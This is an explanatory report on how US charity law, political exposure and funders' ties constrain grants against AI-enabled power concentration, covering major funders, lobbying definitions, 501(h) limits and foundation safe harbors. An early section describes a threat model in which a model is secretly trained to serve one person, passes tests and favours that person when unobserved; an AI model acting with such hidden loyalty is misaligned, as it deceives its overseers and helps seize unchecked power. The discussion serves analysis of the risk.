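# How charity law, political risk and funders' ties limit philanthropy against AI-enabled authoritarianism

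## What work against AI-enabled authoritarianism is and who pays for it

Anti-authoritarian AI work is research, advocacy, engineering and legal action to prevent extreme power concentration, in which a small group holds durable, unchecked control over everyone else. AI could make such control easier to gain, whether the threat comes from a government, a company or a private individual. The field is small, and philanthropy pays for much of it. Governments and AI companies could afford the work many times over, but they are awkward funders because it aims to limit their power. Philanthropy is limited too, because American charity law restricts the use of tax-exempt money to influence legislation and elections, some donors fear political exposure, and many funders have ties to AI companies or governments.

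### How AI could concentrate power

Rulers have always depended on other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can stall, judges can rule against the government and intelligence officers can leak. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, a call for grant applications that closed in July 2026, describes how automation could weaken this protection. Once AI systems fill most of these posts, few people remain whose objection would matter. Large projects of any kind also depend on people's cooperation. According to *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Leaders have to convince a workforce of that size that the plan is at least tolerable, which they wouldn't have to do with an AI workforce. The gravest case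 is military, where developers train autonomous weapons to obey a head of state instead of the law.

A company or government with a clear lead in AI might also keep its strongest models to itself and use them for cyberattacks, weapons research, legal strategy, persuasion and, above all, building better AI, which would extend its lead. A developer, or a spy with access to the training process, could also secretly train a model to serve one person. The model would behave normally in tests and favour that person whenever it could do so unnoticed. Later models that it helps to train could do the same, and governments and armies might adopt them without knowing. Longview considers hard-to-reverse steps of these kinds plausible within five years, though it admits that it has no detailed forecasts.

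It is uncertain how likely any of this is. 80,000 Hours ranks the problem among the world's most pressing, but grants that competition might keep many firms' models about equally strong, that a runaway lead may never appear, and that existing institutions may adapt. People in the field also disagree about the main threat. According to a companion post, *New 80k problem profile*, some worry mainly about the head of an AI company taking over, some about a head of state, and others about economic forces that strip most people of influence without anyone planning it. Which threat a project addresses affects who will fund it. Work against a head of state's abuse of AI can look like opposition to the party in power, while work against a company's abuse can offend donors whose shares finance the grants.

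### What a funder could pay for

Nine kinds of work could in principle reduce the risk, and they differ most in how close they come to party politics. Research is the furthest from it and includes models of how a power grab might unfold, legal analysis, and designs for institutions, such as public-private structures that would keep control over AI widely distributed. Monitoring is nearly as far from party politics. Journalists and open-source analysts can track governments' deals with AI developers, especially unpublicized ones, and find out how agencies use the systems they buy.

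Technical safeguards hinder misuse or help detect it. An engineer can compute a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and check it against an independent registry to detect later tampering. Auditable logs of training data and strict limits on who can access the weights serve the same purpose. Developers can also train models to refuse illegal orders, although this raises the legal question of whether a model should refuse an apparently valid order if it predicts that a court would strike it down. Company policy consists of voluntary commitments by AI developers. A developer might publish limits on what it will supply to governments, disclose how it wants its military models to behave, or give legislators and auditors access to capabilities too dangerous for general release.

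Litigation and agency rules involve the state but don't require a new statute. A civil liberties group could sue over warrantless AI surveillance. An agency could write conditions into its purchasing contracts, or treat the chat logs of government AI systems as official records that it must keep and that courts may inspect. Legislation goes further, with statutes on domestic surveillance, whistleblower protection or compulsory disclosure of what the most advanced systems can do. Drafting such a bill is close to research, but pressing legislators to pass it is lobbying. Public campaigns build the support that legislators look for. Elections determine who votes on the bill and who commands the army and the agencies.

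Technical work cannot easily replace political work. 80,000 Hours notes that powerful people might remove a safeguard once it becomes inconvenient. A better safeguard does little to prevent that; stopping them takes a law, a court or an election defeat. If donors can't or won't fund political work, technical work therefore loses some of its value too.

Public work on AI-enabled authoritarianism can backfire, which gives funders a reason for caution unrelated to charity law or timidity. 80,000 Hours warns that publicity may give ambitious people ideas, mobilise those who stand to gain, or set off a scramble in which each side tries to seize power before its rivals do. Shifting power away from one actor can also hand it to another. Stricter government oversight of AI companies would hinder a takeover by an executive but might help one by an official. Even a technical measure such as a registry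 of model weights could become a tool for a government to control what companies train. A funder who supports only research and engineering may therefore be acting on a judgement about risk, but outsiders can't distinguish that from fear by looking only at the list of grants.

### The legal vehicles

In the United States, a donor who wants a tax deduction has to accept limits on the political work the donation can fund. The main distinction is between charities, which fall under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, and all other organizations.

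| Vehicle | What it is | Lobbying on legislation | Elections | Tax deduction for the donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | A 501(c)(3) organization with money usually from one donor or family; it must pay out about 5% of its assets a year | Penalty tax | Barred, with a penalty tax | Yes |
| Public charity | A 501(c)(3) organization with broad support | Allowed within limits | Barred | Yes |
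| Donor-advised fund | An account at a public charity, from which the donor recommends grants | The host charity's limits apply | Barred | Yes, when the money goes in |
| 501(c)(4) organization | A tax-exempt advocacy group | No limit | Some, if this is not its main activity | No |
| Limited liability company | An ordinary company that a donor owns and can use to give, invest and spend on politics from one pool | No limit under charity law | No limit under charity law; election law applies | Only when it gives to a charity |
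| Super PAC | A political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates | Not its purpose | No limit | No |

Research, monitoring, engineering and most litigation fit comfortably in the first three rows. So does work on agency rules, because federal tax law counts only efforts to influence legislation as lobbying. A public charity can lobby for a particular bill up to a point, and a 501(c)(4) organization can do so without limit. Work to elect or defeat a candidate has to come from the last three rows, where donors can't deduct their gifts.

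### From donor to grantee

Political risk and funders' ties first act when someone who owns stock in a technology company decides whether to give and to what, before any legal documents are drawn up. An owner who expects an investigation, or trouble for her business, may rule out whole subjects. If her fortune consists of AI shares, she may hesitate to fund work that could lower their value. These decisions are harder to study than the effects of a written rule because people don't publish lists of the grants they declined to consider.

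Next she chooses a vehicle for her money, and charity law begins to restrict its use. If she puts the money into a private foundation or a donor-advised fund, she gets a tax deduction but permanently gives up ownership, so she cannot later send it to a super PAC. From then on, the money can fund a study of surveillance law but not a campaign to elect that law's supporters. She may well choose the vehicle years before she has any view on AI.

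Many donors then rely on a grant adviser, an organization that finds and recommends grants while the donor decides and pays. Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking* describes how one such adviser works. Staff draw up a longlist, investigate the most promising projects in two stages, and recommend a grant only if at least two of them consider it exceptional. The donor receives a written report with the case for the grant, the best case against it and numerical predictions of its effects. If she approves, the money comes from her foundation, her donor-advised fund or a fund that Longview manages. An adviser who expects her to refuse has little reason to spend weeks on an investigation, so her fears and ties can affect which projects are investigated without anyone voicing them. Advisers also exercise ordinary prudence at this point. In its 2026 call, Longview asks applicants to identify the downside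 risks of their projects, including that the work "could be misinterpreted and politicized".

The legal limits on charitable money also apply to grantees. Because Longview is a nonprofit with charitable purposes, its call for proposals excludes partisan and election-related projects. Even for-profit grantees must use the money for charitable purposes, and they may have to repay the whole grant if they don't.

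Advocacy groups often run a public charity and a 501(c)(4) organization side by side. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, a list of grants from a single wealthy donor, includes $289,000 for the Center for AI Safety, a charity, and $772,000 for its sister advocacy organization, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Projects with no legal status of their own can use a fiscal sponsor, an existing organization that receives the money for them. The same list names The Hack Foundation as the charity receiving $1.6 million meant for the AI Policy Institute. A sponsored project has to stay within its sponsor's limits on lobbying as well as follow its donor's wishes.

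### The main funders

Yearly totals for the main funders cover everything they support, from malaria vaccines to nuclear policy, so they indicate what these funders could spend on anti-authoritarian AI work, which is far more than they do spend on it. 80,000 Hours wrote in September 2025 that it knew of a few dozen people at a handful of organizations working to reduce the risk, and of one public grant round, worth $4 million, with some further money available privately. Funders may be avoiding the subject, or few people may have brought them anything to fund yet, and the small figures fit both explanations about equally well. The second gets some support from 80,000 Hours' advice that most readers bear the risk in mind for now instead of working on it directly.

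The funder with the most money is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, who made his fortune co-founding Facebook and later the software company Asana. The couple have given away more than $5 billion through it. Good Ventures has no staff, according to *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a Stanford PACS interview with Tuna; the couple work through Coefficient Giving, a grant adviser they co-founded, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Over $200 million of that came from other donors, so Tuna and Moskovitz supplied roughly four-fifths. Technical AI safety, the research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend, received $157 million, up from $46 million a year earlier.

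Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and runs funds that pool their gifts, so its money doesn't come from a single fortune. It reported directing over $50 million in 2025. Its public fund took in only $1.5 million, from 2,171 people. Donors who give more than $100,000 can join private funds, which report only to them so that the money can support confidential or riskier projects. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*, one of these funds backed 18 organizations in its first nine months for work that included advocacy. Published grants may well understate what Longview's donors do about power concentration, and outsiders can't tell by how much. Longview is also not fully separate from Coefficient. In October 2024 Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, listed a grant to Longview of about $16 million for general support.

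The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organizes grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype and later invested in AI companies, including Anthropic. Evaluators estimate how much good each additional dollar would do at each applicant, Tallinn decides how much to defer to each evaluator, software combines the two, and Tallinn makes the final adjustments. The 2025 round recommended $34.33 million, compared with a planned $10 million to $20 million, although close to $10 million of this depends on grantees first raising money elsewhere. The name of one of its three panels, "Freedom Track", is a poor guide to spending on authoritarianism. That panel's largest recommendation, $1.56 million, was for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose main worry is AI that escapes human control. The *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* again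 estimated $10 million to $20 million for the main track of the next round.

Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI and makes grants. Most of its wealth came from one gift in 2021, when Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, donated cryptocurrency then worth about $665 million on paper. The institute was early to offer grants for projects against AI-driven power concentration, with up to $4 million available in 2024. That amount matches the only public funding round in this area that 80,000 Hours knew of a year later.

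Older foundations entered the field through Humanity AI, a coalition of ten that in October 2025 pledged $500 million over five years. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* names Ford, Mellon, Packard, Mozilla and the Omidyar Network among the members, so the money originally came from cars, banking and computers as well as eBay. MacArthur's president, John Palfrey, objected to leaving decisions to "a handful of companies and leaders within them", as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025) reported. But the pledge covers five areas (democracy, education, artists, work and personal security), and each member has to make grants in only one of them. The coalition's first pooled grants totaled more than $18 million, including $10 million set aside for an open call, according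 to Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026).

On paper, the OpenAI Foundation is far larger than any of these funders. It owns 26 percent of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, a stake worth about $130 billion after the company's restructuring in October 2025. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* announced an initial commitment of $25 billion to health and what the company calls AI resilience. A private foundation of that size would have to pay out about $6.5 billion a year. The OpenAI Foundation has no such duty because it is legally a public charity, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) points out. Its giving started small, with $7.5 million in 2024 and a round of $40.5 million in December 2025. In March 2026 OpenAI said that the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion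 over the following year. That autumn, *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for public health data, and *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) described $50 million in grants to 163 local nonprofits. The second program funds community services, the arts and local journalism. Of all this giving, only the support for journalism comes close to addressing who holds power over AI.

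## What US charity law lets foundations and charities do

Charity law is much stricter about elections than about legislation. Even a private foundation, which owes a penalty tax on its own lobbying, may fund charities that lobby.

### The ban on election activity

The election ban, known as the Johnson Amendment after then-Senator Lyndon Johnson, dates from 1954. It prohibits public charities and private foundations from doing even a small amount of campaigning. For example, a research institute that studies AI surveillance can't endorse a candidate who promises to restrict it, and a foundation can't pay for advertisements against a candidate who wants to expand it.

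The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can revoke the exemption of an organization that breaks the ban, and the organization also owes penalty taxes. Under section 4955 of the tax code, printed in Tax Notes' *Taxes on political expenditures of section 501(c)(3) organizations*, it owes 10 percent of what it spent, and a manager who knowingly approved the spending owes 2.5 percent. A charity that spent $50,000 on an advertisement for a candidate would owe $5,000, and its director might owe $1,250. Losing the exemption matters more than these taxes, because donors can no longer deduct their gifts to the charity and private foundations can no longer give to it as freely.

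Since 2025 the government has been trying to stop enforcing the campaign ban against churches. National Religious Broadcasters, an association of Christian media organizations, had sued the IRS in 2024 together with another religious group and two churches. According to Leddy's *Court Strikes Down Proposed Settlement in Johnson Amendment Case*, the agency argued in December 2024 that the plaintiffs could campaign freely if they gave up their exemption and their donors' deductions. In July 2025, under President Trump, it joined them in asking the court to approve a settlement under which the ban would no longer apply when a house of worship spoke to its own congregation about elections from the standpoint of its faith. More than 1,800 nonprofits signed a letter of opposition, fearing that tax-exempt groups would become channels for partisan politics.

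Judge J. Campbell Barker dismissed the case on March 31, 2026. The Anti-Injunction Act bars most suits meant to stop the government from collecting a tax, and he held that this includes a suit to protect a tax exemption. The settlement couldn't change this, because parties can't give a court a power that Congress has withheld. He did not decide whether the ban is constitutional. A church could still sue after paying the tax or losing its exemption, according to National Catholic Register's *Churches Still Barred From Making Political Endorsements as Federal Judge Dismisses Case*.

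In September 2026 the Justice Department asked a federal appeals court to reverse the dismissal. According to The Christian Century's *DOJ asks appeals court to allow churches to endorse political candidates*, the department's brief argues that enforcement would violate the church autonomy doctrine, which keeps civil courts out of churches' internal affairs. *DOJ Asks Fifth Circuit to Revive NRB's Johnson Amendment Case* (da Silva, 2026), written on the plaintiffs' behalf, explains that the appeal concerns the narrower question of whether the judge was right to dismiss the case on procedural grounds. The appeal is still pending.

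The dispute has not yet changed anything for charities that work on AI. The settlement would cover only houses of worship, so a think tank couldn't rely on it even if the appeal succeeded. The IRS can also be lenient with churches without a court order, and its enforcement was already loose, according to Bloomberg Government's *Church Political Speech Leeway Shifts to IRS After Court Ruling* (2026). A secular charity can't count on the same leniency, especially if it criticizes how the government uses AI.

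### What counts as lobbying

Lobbying has a narrower meaning in tax law than in ordinary speech. *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*, a federal regulation published online in the eCFR, defines the term for public charities that have made the 501(h) election. Private foundations use the same definition to determine what their own penalty tax covers.

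Direct lobbying is a communication with a legislator, a legislator's staff or another official who helps shape legislation that refers to specific legislation and reflects a view on it. If the official works outside the legislature, the communication's principal purpose must also be to influence legislation. In one of the regulation's examples, an organization gives a state legislator a paper on the state's environmental problems. This isn't lobbying, because the paper takes no position on any bill or proposal. By the same reasoning, a charity could explain to a senator how AI might concentrate power, as long as it took no position on specific legislation.

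Grassroots lobbying addresses the public and needs one more element, a call to action. A communication contains one if it

- tells readers to contact a legislator or an official involved in the legislation,
- gives a legislator's address or telephone number,
- supplies a petition, postcard or similar material, or
- names a legislator who will vote on the measure as opposed, undecided, the reader's own representative or a member of the committee considering it.

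It is therefore not lobbying for a charity to publish an article that praises a pending bill and urges the legislature to pass it. If the article also names two undecided senators, it generally becomes grassroots lobbying, although naming the bill's main sponsor just to identify the bill doesn't have this effect. Small differences in wording can matter. An advertisement against a farm bill counts as lobbying if it mentions that "the junior Senator from State Z" supports the bill, but not if it complains that most senators from the Farm Belt support it.

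A stricter rule applies to paid advertisements that appear in the mass media within two weeks before a vote on a highly publicized bill. If such an advertisement mentions the bill and takes a view on its subject, the IRS presumes that it is grassroots lobbying, even without a call to action. The organization can rebut the presumption by proving that it regularly runs such advertisements or that the timing was unrelated to the vote. The regulation defines mass media as television, radio, billboards and general newspapers and magazines, but does not include the internet.

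"Legislation" includes budget appropriations and Senate votes on nominees as well as policy bills. A letter asking supporters to demand funding for a bomber is therefore grassroots lobbying. A charity that feared what a proposed defense secretary would do with autonomous weapons could ask the public to write to senators opposing the nomination. This would count as lobbying, not as forbidden election activity. The law treats voters as legislators on ballot measures, so an appeal to vote against one is direct lobbying, which has a higher spending limit than grassroots lobbying.

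A measure can count as specific legislation before anyone has introduced it. The definition includes any "specific legislative proposal that the organization either supports or opposes". If a charity asks readers to demand that their state legislators pass a law that another state already has, it is lobbying even if no bill exists in the readers' state. A treaty that needs the Senate's consent counts once the president's representatives begin negotiating their position on it, so a campaign for or against an international AI agreement could be lobbying years before the Senate receives a text.

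Supporting a general goal isn't lobbying. The regulation describes a pamphlet with a coupon that readers can send to their legislators to say they support a drug-free America. The pamphlet isn't lobbying because people don't widely associate the phrase with any of the drug bills then pending. A similar pamphlet about the "President's plan for a drug-free America" is lobbying because the public associates that name with particular legislation. Many demands about AI fall between these cases. "Congress must protect us from AI surveillance" is clearly a goal, and a two-page outline of a warrant requirement is probably a proposal. A charity whose demand falls between the two has to use its judgement, and a cautious lawyer will tell it to count the cost as lobbying.

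### What falls outside the definition

Much of the work that could restrain AI-enabled power doesn't involve a legislature, so it isn't lobbying. The regulation defines legislative action as introducing, amending, passing, defeating or repealing acts, bills, resolutions and similar items, and it does not count executive, judicial or administrative bodies as legislatures. An organization can send an agency a complete set of proposed rules for carrying out a new statute, and even ask a member of Congress to write to the agency about those rules, without lobbying.

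The same holds for executive orders and procurement terms. Adler & Colvin, a law firm, lists attempts to influence executive, administrative and judicial decisions among the activities that are not lobbying. A charity could therefore spend its whole budget pressing the president to forbid warrantless AI surveillance, or asking the Pentagon to refuse any model without an auditable log. A private foundation could do the same with its own staff. Campaigning for an AI developer to publish limits on what it will sell to governments isn't lobbying either, because a company's board is not a legislature. Nor is litigation, because it seeks a decision from a judge, though a charity that drew on its lawsuit to petition Congress would have to count the petition as lobbying.

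Whether contact with an executive official counts as lobbying depends on what the charity wants the official to do. Asking the White House for an executive order is not lobbying, but asking the public to write to the president in support of a bill is. Under the regulation, a charity may suggest that a park authority buy land even though the authority will need public funds for it. If the charity also supplies the budget request that the authority will submit to the legislature, it is influencing legislation. Similarly, a group could give the Defense Department a proposed contract clause without lobbying, but it would be lobbying if it drafted text for the department to put in the annual defense bill.

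The lobbying rules are especially useful to charities that write technical standards. In one example, an organization writes a safety code for electrical wiring, sells it to the public and sometimes lobbies states to make it compulsory. Because electricians use the code whether or not a state adopts it, researching, writing and distributing it do not count as lobbying. Only the visits to legislators and their associated costs do. A charity that wrote a standard for registering model weights could expect the same treatment if engineers used it. If the standard served only as an attachment to a bill, the argument for that treatment would be much weaker.

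### Research, requested advice and self-defense

Some communications meet the definition of lobbying but don't count as lobbying because an exception applies. The most valuable exception for research organizations covers nonpartisan analysis, study or research. "Nonpartisan" here means that the work presents the relevant facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own conclusions; it has little to do with political parties. Such work may argue for a position and endorse a pending bill, and the organization may send it to every member of Congress.

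The regulation illustrates the standard with studies of pesticides. A report that weighs the advantages and disadvantages of pesticides and concludes that legislators should regulate them promptly qualifies, but a fact sheet that reaches a similar conclusion and leaves out contrary experiments does not. Distribution must be balanced too, so an organization can't send its report only to people who already agree with it. It also can't broadcast a program supporting a bill at 8 p.m. on a Thursday and the program opposing it at 7 a.m. on a Sunday. A qualifying study may name undecided senators, but it loses the exception if it tells readers to write to them.

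Later use can turn research into lobbying. Suppose a charity spends $5,000 on a balanced report meant mainly for a campaign, hardly distributes it, and then mails it to 10,000 people with a request to contact their legislators. The costs of both the report and the mailing count as grassroots lobbying. If the charity first sends the report, without the request, to universities and newspapers on the scale usual for such work, only the cost of the mailing counts. Research costs also count only if the charity paid them less than six months before it first used the report with such a request.

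Foundations that fund research have extra protection if a grantee later uses a study to lobby. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Propaganda influencing legislation* (2012), the grant ordinarily counts as a lobbying expense only if the foundation gave the money mainly for lobbying, or knew or should have known that the charity was preparing the study mainly for that purpose.

Charities and foundations may also give technical advice to a legislature or an agency that asks for it in writing. The request must come from the body itself or from one of its committees or subcommittees, and the answer must be available to every member of the requesting body. A phone call or a letter from a single senator isn't enough. Once a committee has asked properly, the answer need not be balanced, and it can include opinions if the committee requested them or if they relate directly to the information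 it requested. The few people who understand how a developer might train secret loyalties into a model can therefore recommend wording for a law without lobbying, provided a committee is willing to ask them in writing.

The self-defense exception covers legislation that could affect an organization's existence, powers, duties or tax-exempt status, or its donors' right to deduct their gifts. A charity may lobby legislators about such a bill, or propose one itself, without counting the expense as lobbying. The exception doesn't cover appeals to the public. It would cover lobbying legislators against a bill that let officials revoke the exemptions of nonprofits that criticize the government, but not lobbying them about AI surveillance.

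Private foundations can also talk to officials about programs that they fund, or might fund, jointly with the government. For example, a foundation could talk with an agency about sharing the costs of an independent registry of AI models. Foundations may not use these conversations to press for unrelated legislation.

### How much a public charity may lobby

By default, a public charity loses its tax exemption if lobbying is a "substantial part" of what it does. The test has no fixed percentage, which makes planning difficult. Congress added the 501(h) election in 1976 because of concerns about this test, according to Tax Notes. For a charity that makes the election, a scale based on its exempt-purpose spending sets the lobbying limit. That spending is what the charity spends on its charitable work, including administration and lobbying but excluding the costs of a separate fundraising unit.

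The scale in the U.S. Code's *Internal Revenue Code § 4911* allows lobbying worth 20 percent of the first $500,000 of this spending, 15 percent of the next $500,000, 10 percent of the $500,000 after that and 5 percent of everything above $1.5 million, up to a maximum of $1 million. No more than a quarter of the allowance may go to grassroots lobbying. For a charity that spends $4 million a year, the calculation is

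$$0.20 \times 500{,}000 + 0.15 \times 500{,}000 + 0.10 \times 500{,}000 + 0.05 \times 2{,}500{,}000 = 350{,}000.$$

The charity may spend up to $350,000 on lobbying. All of that can go to direct lobbying, but no more than $87,500 can go to grassroots lobbying.

| Exempt-purpose spending | Lobbying limit | Limit as a share of spending | Grassroots limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $100,000 | 20% | $25,000 |
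| $1.5 million | $225,000 | 15% | $56,250 |
| $4 million | $350,000 | 8.75% | $87,500 |
| $17 million | $1 million | 5.9% | $250,000 |
| $50 million | $1 million | 2% | $250,000 |

The scale is generous to small organizations, and most of the field's organizations are small. A policy group with a budget of $1.5 million could employ a full-time lobbyist without using its full allowance. Large charities have much less room relative to their budgets. The cap takes effect at $17 million of spending, and Congress has not raised it since 1976, although prices have increased more than fivefold. Grassroots work has the tightest limit. With $87,500 a year, a charity can run an email campaign but not a national advertising campaign. Charity law therefore constrains public campaigns on AI legislation even when donors are willing to fund them.

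A charity that exceeds a limit pays a 25 percent tax on the excess, or on the larger excess if it exceeds both limits. Suppose the $4 million charity spends $300,000 on lobbying, including $150,000 on grassroots work. It is within its total limit but $62,500 over the grassroots limit, so it owes $15,625. It would lose its exemption only if it exceeded a separate, higher ceiling. Under the substantial part test, a charity that lobbies too much can lose its exemption and then owe 5 percent of its lobbying spending. Managers who approved the spending may owe another 5 percent if they knew the charity would probably lose its exemption as a result.

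Because the scale measures spending, unpaid work doesn't count against a charity's lobbying allowance. If volunteers collect signatures for a bill at their own expense, only what the charity spends on recruiting and training them counts. When a charity asks its own members to contact their legislators, the cost counts as direct lobbying, so the grassroots limit doesn't apply.

A group can't multiply its lobbying allowance by splitting into several charities under common control. The law adds together the lobbying of 501(c)(3) organizations if one must follow another's decisions on legislation or if representatives of one can control another's decisions. Lobbying by a sister 501(c)(4) organization isn't counted in this total, which helps to explain why AI advocacy groups so often pair a 501(c)(3) with a 501(c)(4).

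### What private foundations may pay for

Private foundations cannot make the 501(h) election. Section 4945 of the tax code imposes a 20 percent tax on their "taxable expenditures", which include spending on lobbying and elections. A manager who knowingly approves one owes a separate 5 percent tax, up to $10,000. If the foundation doesn't correct the expenditure, it owes a second tax of 100 percent. A foundation that spent $100,000 on its own campaign for a bill would owe $20,000, and another $100,000 if it didn't correct the expenditure.

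The foundation's grantees are in a much better position, because the law provides two safe harbors for grants to public charities that lobby. The first is general support. A foundation that gives a charity money without earmarking any of it for lobbying owes no tax, even if the charity spends all of it on lobbying. An oral agreement to use the money for lobbying counts as earmarking, even if the grant letter says "general support". But the foundation may know that the charity lobbies. In one example from the Code of Federal Regulations, the charity later loses its exemption because it lobbied too much, and the foundation still owes nothing because it had no control over that lobbying.

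The second safe harbor covers grants for a specific project. The IRS's *Specific project grants* says the foundation must not earmark the grant for lobbying, and its grants to the project for the year must not exceed the part of the project's budget that isn't for lobbying. Suppose a charity budgets $200,000 for a project on AI surveillance, including $20,000 for lobbying, which are the amounts in the regulation's own example. That leaves $180,000 for other work. A foundation that gives $150,000 stays within the limit. One that gives the full $200,000 exceeds it by $20,000 and owes a $4,000 tax on the excess.

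The limit applies to each foundation separately. Two foundations could each give this project $100,000 to cover its full cost, including the lobbying, and neither would owe tax because each grant is below $180,000. Alliance for Justice's *The Project Grant Rule* (2023) calls the rule a "secret weapon" for foundations that want to support advocacy.

Foundations don't have to audit the charity's figures. They can rely on its budget, or on a statement signed by one of its officers, unless they have reason to doubt it. In one example, a university's budget for a research project includes no lobbying, but the university uses some of the grant to send someone to testify before Congress on a specific bill. The foundation owes no tax, but it couldn't ignore such news when making the next payment. In another example, a foundation pays $40,000 a year toward a project whose $100,000 annual budget includes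 $50,000 for lobbying. It then learns that the charity spent $90,000 on lobbying in the first year. If it pays the second installment anyway and the charity again spends $90,000 on lobbying, the foundation owes tax on $30,000 of that payment.

Grants to organizations that aren't public charities follow stricter rules. A private foundation that funds a 501(c)(4) organization must exercise expenditure responsibility, a system of checks and reports, and expressly prohibit lobbying with the money in the grant agreement. The foundation could pay such a group to study AI surveillance, but not to do the unlimited lobbying that donors usually value it for.

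Community foundations and other grantmakers with public charity status have more freedom than private foundations. They can earmark a grant for lobbying and count it against their own lobbying limit, as Alliance for Justice's *How Can Foundations Support Policy Change* explains. The recipient also has to count the money against its own limit when it spends it. A grantmaker that has made the 501(h) election can avoid this double counting by following the same safe harbors as a private foundation.

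### Why many foundations are stricter than the law

Many foundations forbid all grantees to use their grants for lobbying, although the law requires this only for recipients that aren't public charities. Alliance for Justice criticizes standard grant letters that rule out "any propaganda or attempt to influence legislation". It doesn't say how many foundations use such letters, and it may be especially alert to them because it encourages advocacy funding. These sources don't establish what share of foundation grants the practice affects, and they contain no evidence about AI funders in particular.

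Foundations do less than the law allows partly because they misunderstand it. The mistaken belief that they must prohibit lobbying is popular, according to Alliance for Justice. Professional guidance can also be stricter than the law. The Council on Foundations, a membership body for grantmakers, says in its guide *Rules of Advocacy & Lobbying* that a foundation answering a legislature's request for technical help may not include specific recommendations on legislation. But the regulation allows recommendations that were requested or that relate directly to the request. A program officer who followed the guide would withhold these recommendations without knowing they were legal.

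A foundation's incentives also favor a ban on lobbying. The foundation pays the tax if a grant goes wrong, and its managers may owe part of it personally. But the grantee bears the loss when a needless ban prevents useful lobbying, and the foundation may never hear about it. A single template strict enough for a 501(c)(4) organization or a company is also safe for every other recipient, and it saves staff from studying a project's budget. Adler & Colvin suggests a more precise agreement, which states that the foundation hasn't earmarked the grant for lobbying. This protects the foundation and leaves the charity free to lobby. The firm also notes that some foundations may want a full ban in certain situations, and a donor who objects to a particular bill is entitled to insist on one.

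These clauses can leave a charity with much less to spend on lobbying than the law allows. The charity in the earlier example may legally spend $350,000 of its $4 million on lobbying, but if its donors prohibit lobbying with $3.9 million of that money, it can spend only $100,000. So an AI policy charity may do little lobbying for reasons other than the legal limit. It may have signed restrictive grant agreements, never made the 501(h) election, or decided that research was a better use of its staff.

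### The rules applied to the SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The act was only a discussion draft in Congress at the start of December 2026, but supporting or opposing it can already count as lobbying because it is a specific legislative proposal.

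| Activity | Legal category | Public charity with a 501(h) election | Private foundation acting itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks a senator's aide to have the senator support the draft | Direct lobbying | Counts toward the total limit | Penalty tax |
| Praises the draft on its website without a call to action | Not lobbying | No limit | Allowed |
| Adds "call your senators" to the same article | Grassroots lobbying | Counts toward both limits | Penalty tax |
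| Publishes a balanced study that endorses the draft | Nonpartisan analysis | No limit | Allowed |
| Answers a committee's written request for advice on the evaluators' powers | Technical advice | No limit | Allowed |
| Asks an agency to require outside testing in its AI contracts | Not lobbying | No limit | Allowed |
| Urges a developer to admit outside evaluators voluntarily | Not lobbying | No limit | Allowed |
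| Runs advertisements to re-elect the draft's sponsors | Election activity | Barred | Barred |

Small changes in the facts would move some of these activities to another row. If the senator's aide phones a charity to ask for comments on the draft, and the charity sends back a version edited to its preferred wording, the charity is lobbying, because the request did not come in writing from a committee. To count as nonpartisan analysis, a study that endorses the draft must also deal fairly with the case against it, so a study might not qualify if it ignored the risk of an official using the evaluators to gain control over AI companies.

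The timing of a study's release can also affect whether its cost counts as lobbying. Say the $4 million charity spends $120,000 on a balanced study of the draft, $60,000 on visits to congressional offices and $40,000 on a public petition. If it first distributes the study widely among universities and journalists, its lobbying comes to $100,000, of which $40,000 is grassroots, and both figures are within its limits. If it spends the same amounts but writes the study mainly for the campaign, pays for it within the six months before the petition and releases it only with the petition, the study also counts as grassroots lobbying. Its grassroots total is then $160,000, which is $72,500 over the limit, and it owes $18,125 in tax.

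A private foundation could support the well-planned version with a project grant of up to $120,000, the part of the budget that isn't for lobbying. It could also give the charity any amount as general support, and the charity could spend that money on the petition, as long as the two had no written or oral agreement that it would.

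## Political money outside charity law and what it costs a donor

A donor who gives up the tax deduction escapes nearly all of these limits. Election law still caps what one person may give a candidate, makes many donors' names public and bars some people from giving at all.

### Where the money can go

A 501(c)(4) organization, which can lobby freely and do some election work, offers a donor the most privacy. Its public tax return doesn't name its donors. If it buys advertisements for or against a federal candidate, it has to name people who gave more than $200 for that purpose, but a gift for its general work usually stays private. Foreign citizens may pay for its research, but unless they hold a green card, they may not pay for election work by it or anyone else in the United States.

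A limited liability company, the form Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan chose for the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, doesn't have to publish a list of its gifts, although some recipients must report them. A donor can't use one to avoid the limits on gifts to federal candidates. A company taxed as a corporation may not give to those candidates at all, and gifts from a single-owner company that isn't taxed that way count as the owner's.

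For the 2026 elections a person could give each federal candidate $3,500 for the primary and $3,500 for the general election, with no limit on the number of candidates. Campaigns must report the name and employer of anyone who gives more than $200. Corporations and federal contractors may not give, but their employees may.

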